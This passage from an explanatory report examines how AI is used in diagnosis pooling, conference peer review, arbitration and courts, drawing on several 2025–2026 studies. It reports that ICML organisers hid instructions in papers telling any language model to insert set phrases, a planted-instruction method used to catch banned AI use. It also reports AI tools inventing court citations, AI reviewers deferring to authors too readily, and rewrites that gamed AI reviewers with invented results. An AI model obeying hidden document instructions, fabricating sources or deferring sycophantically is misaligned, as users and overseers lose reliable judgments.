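The models in the pooling study date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The study's figures suggest that physicians add less to a better model. With the weakest of the five models, a single physician could correct the model's diagnosis in about 20% of all cases (38% of the 54% that the model missed). With the strongest, the figure was about 10% (30% of 34%). If a newer model missed 10% of diagnoses and a physician still got 30% of those right, adding the physician could raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. The cases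 that such a model missed might also be unusually hard for people.

Merging can also produce a worse list than a very accurate model would alone, because physicians' wrong answers can push the model's right ones down. The merging rule limits this only if its weights are up to date. Weights calculated for GPT-4 would give physicians' answers too much influence if used with a much better successor.

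Comparisons of average accuracy cannot show whether physicians still have something to add, because a less accurate member of a group can help if it is right on cases the others get wrong. Results from five models from two years ago cannot show this for a 2026 model either. A hospital could measure it fairly cheaply by having physicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, then counting the cases in which they were right and the model was wrong.

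## Conference peer review with AI reviews beside human ones

Academic peer review also pools opinions, but a person decides how much each one counts, whereas the formula that pooled diagnoses used weights fixed in advance. In computer science, peer review happens largely at conferences, which review full papers and can be as prestigious as journals. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

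Several reviewers each read a paper, write a report and give a score. The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then weighs the reports, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. At ICML, senior area chairs go over the borderline papers and help the organisers make the final decisions.

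Area chairs differ widely in how they do this. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 of them in 2023. When reviewers disagreed, 18 relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and came from people who took part in the discussion. Five gave more weight to reviewers whose expertise matched the paper. Some read the papers themselves and championed the ones they liked, while others acted more like judges and followed the reviewers' consensus. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper and others several hours.

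Favouring long, detailed reviews makes sense when people write them, because detail takes effort. A language model can produce pages of detail about any paper, so an area chair who favours such reviews could give an AI's review too much weight. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

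Human panels are not a very reliable standard of comparison. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on about 25% of them. Because conferences reject most submissions, this means a second committee would reject roughly half the papers the first one accepts.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, added an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the pilot in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews and one clearly labeled AI review. Area chairs and senior committee members could read all of them when choosing which papers would advance to the second phase. Those papers received more human reviews, and their authors could reply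 to every review, including the AI's, before the final discussion.

The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Its role was therefore advisory, although a long list of weaknesses can hurt a paper's chances even without a score.

The system first converted each paper into text that a language model could read easily. The model then examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and how the paper frames it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. At each stage, it had access to the results of the earlier ones and could run code to check calculations and search the web for related research. It then combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and missing details, and wrote a final version. Another program checked the reviews for problems such as revealing an author's identity,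 and a person inspected the serious warnings. The whole set of reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper.

To test the system, the researchers used a language model to insert errors into published papers, making 783 altered versions. The full system found the inserted error in 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It found 76.4% of correctness errors but only 44.8% of significance errors. Another model judged whether each review had found the error. No people reviewed the altered papers, so the test cannot show whether the AI would have caught more errors than a human reviewer.

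### What committee members reported

After the reviews came out, the organisers surveyed authors and committee members. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Committee members answered three questions relevant to how the AI affected the panel.

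| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |

Even at face value, 13.8% is a sizable effect. If each of two reviewers independently had that chance of changing their view, at least one would do so on about 26% of papers, or some 5,900 at AAAI-26.

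Nearly half of the respondents thought the AI had found something a person would struggle to catch, yet far fewer changed their evaluation. Reviewers may have relied too little on the AI and dismissed serious problems, or they may have rightly judged that the problems were real but minor. The survey did not measure whether the AI's criticisms were correct, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

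Reviewers' own accounts of how an AI review influenced them are also unreliable. A reviewer who reads an AI's criticism and then notices the same weakness in the paper may sincerely believe they found it independently. A reviewer who deferred to the AI may not want to admit it. Others may say the AI changed their mind when rereading the paper would have done so anyway.

The respondents may not have been typical either. The committee had more than 28,000 members, but the survey received only 1,434 responses from them about AI reviews. Enthusiasts and opponents had more reason to reply than people who had skimmed the AI review and forgotten it. Only 12 of the responses came from area chairs, whose recommendations matter most. Even if an AI review changed no reviewer's mind, it could decide a borderline paper by giving the area chair a reason to reject it.

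### Trials that randomised AI help

An earlier experiment shows how much survey answers can differ from what people do. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used an AI to give reviewers feedback on their reviews for its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for this feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and area chairs never saw them.

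Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reports, compared with 9.4% of those not selected for it. The feedback therefore prompted roughly one reviewer in six to revise. Reports revised after feedback grew by an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. Reviewers selected for feedback were also more likely to change their scores after the authors replied.

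In a separate study, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had used the feedback. While 78.4% said they had intended to revise their reports, 56.9% said they had done so. This second figure is more than twice the rate in the conference's records. The records excluded very small edits, and the people who volunteered for the survey were probably more interested in the tool than most reviewers, which may explain the difference. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. One respondent reported making "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

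ICML 2026 let some reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. It barred other reviewers from using them at all. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues randomly put 1,686 under the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

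Despite this result, AI may still have had an influence, because many people broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers that told any language model to include two specific phrases in its output. This method caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. A committee that bans AI may therefore be a mixed human and AI panel without knowing it.

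Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to one rule or the other and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Because some reviewers broke the rules, AI use differed only modestly between the two groups. In a sample of reviews, detection software classified 48.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the permissive rule. The difference in scores was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. If the rule affected scores only through the 13% of reviews whose classification it changed, AI could have moved those scores by about half a point each without the trial detecting it.

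The trial also did not test a separate AI review like AAAI's. To do that, a conference could generate an AI review for every paper but show it to the committee for only a random half. Outside readers would rate how favourable each AI review was. Some decisions would agree with the AI review even where the committee had not seen it, because both would reflect the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The AI review's influence would be the extra agreement in the half where the committee could read it.

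Comparing the two halves' acceptance rates would not be enough, because a conference has limited room and an AI could change which papers get in without changing how many do. The test could at best measure the extra agreement to within about two percentage points, assuming as many papers as AAAI-26, about a quarter of them accepted, and half of the AI reviews favourable. It would measure the AI's influence but not whether that influence was good. To judge that, the organisers would need to check the decisions against something else, such as errors that readers found after publication.

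A 2026 experiment at NeurIPS tests AI as an adviser to reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work unassisted, use a language model freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The experiment records every exchange between reviewer and model, so it will not have to rely on reviewers' memories.

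### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Everyone at AAAI-26 could see which review came from the AI. At ICLR 2026, reviewers were allowed to use language models, and many apparently submitted reviews that a model had written in full. Each of those reviews included a score and counted as one of the panel's own.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers. Pangram's detection software had classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated. To check the software, the researchers found 58 cases in which authors had publicly accused a reviewer of using AI to write the review. The software had classified 50 of these reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. The accusations were not proof, but authors often had concrete evidence, such as citations of papers that did not exist.

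The researchers then used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each kind of score predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one.

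| Papers | Average human score | Average AI score | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI review (8,015) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each (1,850) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Baumann and colleagues take the first row as evidence that relying on AI reviews has a practical downside. But the comparison is circular, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews. A score that helps determine a decision will predict it, whether or not it is a good judgment of the paper.

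As an extreme case, suppose three people and an AI score every paper at random, and the area chair accepts the papers with the highest averages. The average human score would correlate at 0.87 with the overall average, and the AI's score at 0.5. The human scores would predict the decisions better than the AI's, and all four scores together would predict them perfectly, even though none of them contained information about quality. The real results fall in the same order.

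The number of reviews explains much of the gap. Most of the papers had more human than AI reviews, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single one. When the researchers looked only at papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank from 11 points to under five. The remaining gap may be because area chairs gave human reviews more weight, perhaps because they suspected which ones were AI-written. Human reviewers may also have noticed the same things as the area chairs. Neither explanation shows that the human scores were more accurate.

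Adding the AI scores to the human ones improved the prediction considerably, from 0.822 to 0.884. Area chairs evidently took the AI-generated reviews into account, unless the AI scores reflected other things that influenced the decisions. This fits what area chairs told Arous and colleagues about detailed reviews, since the AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, which estimated that AI had assisted at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out that the study inferred AI use rather than observed it. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users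 received better papers, but lenient or hurried reviewers could still be more likely to use AI.

The same difficulty affects a more recent result about area chairs. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, they found that meta-reviews with signs of AI use recommended acceptance more often than other meta-reviews with the same reviewer scores. If AI caused the difference, it would matter more than a lenient review, because the area chair's recommendation influences the decision more than any one reviewer's score.

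### How alike AI reviews are

A second review is most useful when it contains a point missing from the first. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were in meaning, much as the tangram experiment did for descriptions, with identical reviews scoring 1. AI-generated reviews of different ICLR 2026 papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it roughly halved when the researchers compared reviews of similar length.

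The researchers found a much larger difference when they generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. When they compared only the weaknesses and questions, the human figure fell to 0.658, but the AI figure was still 0.835. The AI reviews therefore overlapped in their criticisms as well as in their summaries of the paper.

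The simulation probably exaggerates how repetitive real AI reviews are. All of its reviews came from two models with the same instructions, and Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of AI-generated reviews that people had submitted, no phrase of that length appeared in more than 1% of the reviews. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, and may add their own points.

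The AIs also agreed on scores more than human reviewers did. GPT's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.49, while those of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the conference. Agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because more reliable reviewers would also agree more. The low human figure suggests that individual reviewers' scores are mostly noise. By a standard formula, the average of four human scores would agree with the average of another four about as well as GPT agreed with Claude.

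The correlation between an AI's score and a person's is more worrying. It was 0.15, when it should have been about 0.26 if all the reviewers were measuring the same quality and erring only at random. The AIs seem to have agreed partly about something the human reviewers were not scoring, which could be a merit that people overlook or a shared taste for a certain style of writing. However, 60 papers are too few to be confident that the shortfall is real.

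Because language models tend to share mistakes, adding a second AI review to a paper may contribute little. AAAI-26 gave each paper only one AI review, but a single system wrote them all. If it undervalued an unusual kind of research, every paper of that kind would meet the same objection. A human reviewer's prejudice affects only the few papers they read, and the authors can hope for different reviewers next time.

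### The case for AI reviewers and the case against

Supporters of AI reviews can point out that human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. AI reviews are also cheap and quick, and they do not require a willing expert.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim. On every measure they could construct, they found AI reviews better than human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who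 did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) found in *ReviewerToo* that writing a good review is a different skill from judging a paper. They gave 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025 to a panel of AI reviewers, all based on the open model gpt-oss-120b but with different instructions, such as to concentrate on theory or on experiments. Another AI combined their reports and decided whether to accept each paper.

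| Who judged the papers | Matched ICLR's decision |
|---|---|
| Rejecting every paper | 54.5% |
| AI reviewer focused on experiments | 67.6% |
| AI reviewer focused on theory | 71.9% |
| Majority vote of the AI reviewers | 75.1% |
| AI panel with an AI chair | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

The AI panel was slightly worse than the average human reviewer at predicting the decision, but came within about two points. The humans had an advantage because their reviews, unlike the AI's, had influenced the decisions, though the AI also benefited from being compared as a whole panel against one person. A language model that compared the texts of the reviews rated the AI panel's far above the average human's, but models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

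The AI reviewers became less reliable after another AI replied to their criticisms on the authors' behalf. They then accepted too many papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models defer to authors too readily. A conference that invites an AI to join the discussion could therefore lose some of the benefit of the AI's first, independent review.

Authors can also tailor their papers to AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of their 60 papers, along with an AI's review of it, and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. AI reviewers then raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments, and some of the rewritten papers contained invented results. No human reviewers scored the new versions, so part of the increase may reflect clearer writing. AAAI-26 avoided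 the simplest form of this problem by leaving scores out of its AI reviews, although authors could still rewrite a paper until an AI stopped criticising it.

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use current AI systems to produce reviews, but they accept AI help with tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding nonexistent references. AAAI-26's results support a similar division of work. Its AI system was much better at finding errors in correctness than problems with significance, and the most common complaint in written comments was that it misjudged papers' novelty and importance. An area chair can check whether an equation is wrong, but cannot check an AI's opinion that a paper is unimportant in the same way.

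But checking takes time. Baumann and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 35% for current tools that look for errors in papers. An area chair who spends ten minutes on each paper cannot investigate many false alarms, and may either trust the whole list or ignore it.

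## Arbitrators and judges who work from AI analysis and drafts

In some arbitrations and courts, an AI now drafts the decision, whereas an area chair who reads an AI's review still has to decide what to recommend. A person revises and signs the draft, but the signed text may not show how much of the decision was their own, as with the complaints officer's ready-made reply.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

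In legal arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute and to accept the arbitrator's award as binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, introduced the AI Arbitrator in late 2025. It is for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

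1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the case file.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

Both parties must agree to use the system. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and had experts refine it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the restriction to documents excludes disputes that depend on whether to believe a witness.

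The second step gives the parties a good chance to catch factual errors. A builder who submitted 40 invoices has money at stake and will probably notice if the summary mentions only 39. But each party checks the summary of its own submissions, so it may keep quiet about an error in its favour.

An accurate summary can still lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a contract requires the builder to report delays within 10 days, and the AI correctly notes that the builder took 12 but overlooks another clause that extends the deadline over public holidays. The AAA does not show the parties the draft award, so only the arbitrator could notice the mistake before the award became binding.

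The American Arbitration Association's current outline, *AI Arbitrator*, seems to give the parties a larger role. It describes a system that identifies the key issues and produces an analysis of the case for the parties to "validate or edit". If the analysis covers the legal issues as well as the facts, the parties could also catch some errors of reasoning.

### Whether the arbitrator catches the rest

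The fourth step is the last chance to correct the AI, but the draft may anchor the arbitrator, who starts from a complete answer with reasons. Complete but wrong answers misled even very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and the Milan experiment suggests that forming a view before reading the draft may not help much. Arbitrators may do better because they have longer to think than radiologists and must take responsibility for their written reasons.

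The draft's citations should help an arbitrator catch unsupported claims, because the arbitrator can open the cited document and check it. Citations are less useful for catching omissions, because they don't lead the arbitrator to a document that the AI left out. To find such a document, the arbitrator has to read the file, much as a radiologist has to search the whole image for a cancer that the AI failed to mark.

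Reading the file takes time, and the system's main selling point is that it saves time. The AAA advertises costs 35–45% lower and decisions 20–25% sooner. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more optimistic projection of 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, or 40–50% sooner. Such figures had little real experience behind them in early 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March.

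The AAA does not seem to have published how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts. That rate, like any agreement rate, would not show whether arbitrators were right to leave a draft unchanged. A better test would be to insert errors into drafts for old cases and count how many the arbitrators corrected.

This matters more as the system spreads. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA expects to eventually extend it to areas such as consumer and employment law. One side in those disputes may have no lawyer and be less able to spot a gap in a summary. A single system would also write every draft, as with the AI reviews at AAAI-26, so it could misread a common type of contract clause in many cases.

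### An award that cited decisions nobody had made

In April 2026, a Canadian judge annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on sources that did not exist. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The AI Arbitrator was not involved, and the parties had not agreed to any use of AI.

The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a dispute over payment between the Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider in Montreal, and the local health authority. The centre signed contracts with the authority in August 2019 but admitted its first client only in July 2022. It wanted about $1.2 million for the period in between. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that autumn.

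The contract allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent one in August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The case went to an arbitrator from a list of ten names in the agreement. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They argued that it was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let contracts change the legal time limit for bringing a claim, in this case three years. They also argued that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure, because an AI appeared to have written the award.

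### Why only the second argument succeeded

The public policy argument failed. A Quebec court can annul an award on that ground only if the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles, not just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The judge, Martin Sheehan, found no such conflict. The 90-day limit applied to the notice required before a claim, and the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave builders 120 days for a similar notice.

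The arbitrator's result was therefore legally defensible, but his reasons were not. He supported his conclusion with an article that nobody could find, and with three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award that did not exist. The case numbers he gave for the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. These five were the only authorities he cited in his own reasoning, as all the others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

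The invented authorities also supported a legal mistake. The award treated the 90-day limit as a forfeiture clause, under which a party loses an existing right by acting too late. Sheehan noted that in Quebec a forfeiture has to come from legislation, and that this deadline was not a forfeiture. With real precedents, the arbitrator might have reached the same result through sounder reasoning, or a different result.

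The health authority objected that Quebec law does not list AI use among the grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but the law does list failure to follow the agreed procedure. The authority also argued that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. A civil court only has to find that a fact is more likely than not, and Sheehan considered the false sources enough to meet that standard. They showed that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

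Sheehan said that delegation breaks the agreed procedure because the parties choose a particular person to decide their case, and that person must keep the deliberations secret. Sheehan also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. People sometimes discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, and an arbitrator who leaves the writing to someone else loses that chance.

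The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Since the first argument against the 90-day limit failed, the new arbitrator could well dismiss the claim again.

### Assistance or delegation

Sheehan allows arbitrators to get help from research assistants, clerks, translators and colleagues, and to rely on the lawyers' notes. The judgment also finds nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and mentions lawyers who use language models to search, summarise or improve the wording of a text. But arbitrators may not let another person or a program take control of the reasons.

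The health authority cited earlier cases in which Canadian courts had upheld immigration decisions made with software called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. Chinook displays an applicant's information in a spreadsheet and does not assess it.

A court will not automatically set aside an award because it contains a wrong reference or some AI-drafted text. The court has to weigh how serious the breach was, how much it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. All three counted against this award because the false sources were central to its reasoning.

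New York sets a slightly different limit. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes guidance from an advisory committee of the state's courts, under which a judge may delegate drafting to an AI but not judgment. It also reports that judges should independently validate the AI's output before relying on it. Letting judges delegate drafting assumes that they can reach a sound decision before the reasons are written, and Sheehan's argument about writing gives reason to doubt this. The difference matters in practice because more than 60% of 112 federal judges who answered a recent American survey used at least one AI tool.

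The AI Arbitrator would probably pass Sheehan's test if everyone followed its procedure, because the parties agree in advance to an AI draft. But they also agree that a human arbitrator will review it. If the arbitrator signed the draft without reviewing it, a party could argue that this broke the agreement, just as the Quebec award did.

The party would first have to find out that the arbitrator had relied on AI. The Quebec court could see this only because the citations were false. If the AI had cited the real decision about the 120-day notice, the arbitrator could have signed the draft unread and nobody would have had reason to suspect it. As AI systems invent fewer sources, courts will have this clue less often, even if arbitrators check no more carefully.

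False citations prove that the arbitrator did not check his sources, but they leave some doubt about what he delegated. He may have made up his mind at the hearing and used an AI only to find support. Sheehan did not need to settle this, because an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to an AI and does not check them has already delegated part of his job.

### What Pakistani judges asked an AI to do

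Researchers can observe delegation more directly by recording what judges ask for. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash did this in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in Pakistan. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws, gives the model the ten most relevant passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

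The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures on tasks such as drafting, summarising and checking answers against sources. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The control group received the general course but not JudgeGPT.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
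|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge by week 40 | nearly 60 | about 20 | none |
| Prompts per judge by week 40 | over 200 | under 50 | none |

Judges who took the targeted course used the tool much more. They were also 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to report using some form of generative AI at least weekly. However, most of them had started up to 11 months before the control group, and AI use may have changed in the meantime. Among those who started at the same time, the difference was about eight points and could be due to chance. In the control group, 55% of judges also reported weekly use.

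### Whether the courts resolved more cases

Mehmood and colleagues also report that districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. A district where 20% of judges had taken the targeted course by spring 2024 resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average.

That estimate looks too large. An average district has about 20 judges, so four of them would have taken the course, and each would have had to account for some 450 extra cases. Yet judges in the targeted course sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks, so each prompt would have had to save enough work for about two more cases.

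The comparison between districts is also weaker than the comparison between judges. The researchers randomised which of the enrolled judges got JudgeGPT first, but enrolment was voluntary, so a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered. The summary statistics also list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for this share, which cannot exceed 1, so either that table or the data behind the estimate must contain an error. The result still remained positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

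Appeals fell slightly, from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, so there was no sign that judges were rushing out bad decisions. But the records cover only appeals within the district courts. Higher courts may take years to reverse a decision, and litigants who cannot afford to appeal are not counted.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later judgment better in 59% of comparisons for judges who took the targeted course and 42% for the control group, a marginally significant difference. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as with each other (71% and 73%), so the measure has some value. However, it mostly captures how clear and well reasoned a judgment looks and cannot show whether the right party won.

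### How the researchers measured delegation

To study delegation, Mehmood and colleagues had a language model read the judges' prompts, without the chatbot's replies, and classify what each judge was asking for. "Substantive AI delegation" meant asking the AI to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge, for instance, asked whether an accused person in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. When a judge had already decided on an acquittal and asked the AI to draft the order, the request counted as a "judge-specified task."

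| What the judge wanted | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Information about the law | nearly 60% |
| A task the judge had specified | 20% |
| Substantive delegation | 20% |

The targeted course shifted judges' use of AI towards tasks they had specified themselves. They asked for more help with improving and summarising text, and asked fewer open legal questions, which the course had warned could lead the AI to invent answers. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that training helped judges keep control of their decisions. Their discussion gives no figure for how much delegation changed.

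Even if training reduced the share of tasks that judges delegated, it probably increased the number, because judges who took the targeted course sent more than four times as many prompts. The number would have risen unless the share fell by more than three-quarters. Judges still delegated to JudgeGPT in at most about 4% of their cases, since a fifth of 200 prompts is 40 and the average judge decides roughly 1,000 cases in 40 weeks. They may also have delegated tasks to ChatGPT or similar tools, which the researchers could not monitor.

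A prompt doesn't show how a judge used the answer. If judges are classified by their prompts, one who requests a full opinion and then rewrites it counts as delegating, while one who asks a general legal question and copies the reply into a judgment does not. The Quebec court, by contrast, could read the finished award but not the exchange that produced it. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to compare the AI's replies with the final judgments and know which replies were wrong.

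### Checking debt cases with an AI assistant

Reviewing requests for default judgments is a more routine legal task, and the answers can be marked right or wrong. In California, a company that buys old debts must meet a list of requirements before a court will issue a default judgment against a debtor who has not responded. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven of these requirements and tested it with 66 law students.

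The assistant first uses the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. A program then searches for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then decides whether the case meets the requirement and writes an explanation with links to the highlighted passages. This check should prevent the kind of invented source that undid the Quebec award, although the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation.

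The students had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Three law student research assistants had independently labelled every case, and the majority label counted as correct. Students with the assistant got an average of 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements right and took 26% less time. The table shows the four requirements that cases most often failed.

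| Requirement | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with assistant | Assistant alone | Defects caught unaided | Defects caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proven and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address proven | 86% | 91% | 89% | 75% | 67% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 90% | 93% | 58% | 95% |
| Balance of the debt proven | 86% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 76% |

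Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. For the address and the balance, students with the assistant caught slightly fewer defects than those without it, but the differences were only two cases and one case respectively and may be due to chance. If real, they would fit the pattern among the British mammogram readers, who were misled more by what an AI failed to flag than by its false alarms.

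Worledge and colleagues do not report how accurate students were when the assistant was wrong, and readers can infer little about this from the overall figures. On the date of last payment, the assistant was wrong in 14% of cases and students using it were wrong in 12%. The share of the assistant's errors that students accepted could be anywhere from zero, if all the students' errors were their own, to about 85%, if they made no errors of their own. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, discussed earlier, is more informative about over-reliance because it found that people caught most of the wrong recommendations.

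The students' task was easier to check than an arbitrator's. To verify the date of a last payment, they could click the citation and read the bank record. An arbitrator can verify a date in a draft award just as quickly, but has no similar way to check whether a delay was serious enough to justify ending a contract. The results therefore better support giving people AI analysis with precise citations than giving them a finished decision.

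### Fair in appearance and checked in fact

A person's name on a decision may reassure the people it affects, whether or not that person checked anything. The Sheehan judgment is concerned with accuracy, but it also warns that people could lose confidence in the courts if they believe an opaque machine made a decision. It quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's view that people are more likely to feel fairly treated when they receive written reasons. But written reasons are weaker evidence of real care once an AI can write plausible ones for either side in seconds.

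The parties' review of the AI Arbitrator's summaries also has two purposes, to check the AI's understanding and to reassure the parties. According to Mayer Brown, parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments, and the review helps confirm that the AI did. A company that has corrected its own summary may well feel heard, but it still cannot tell how long the arbitrator spent on the draft award.

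Human review can fail even without AI. Worledge and colleagues examined 100 requests for default judgment at the Californian court, whose staff have only a few minutes to review each case. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old, but the court had not rejected any of the 100 on those grounds. An AI assistant that led the reviewers to catch even half of those defects would have made the process fairer, whether or not it seemed fairer to the debtors.

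## AI jurors in mock trials

The Quebec court could detect the arbitrator's reliance on AI because his award gave reasons. A jury usually announces only its verdict, so a court would struggle to tell whether an AI juror had invented a fact or how much the other jurors had deferred to it. No court seats AI jurors, so the evidence on how they would behave comes from mock trials and laboratory tests.

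### An acquittal in North Carolina

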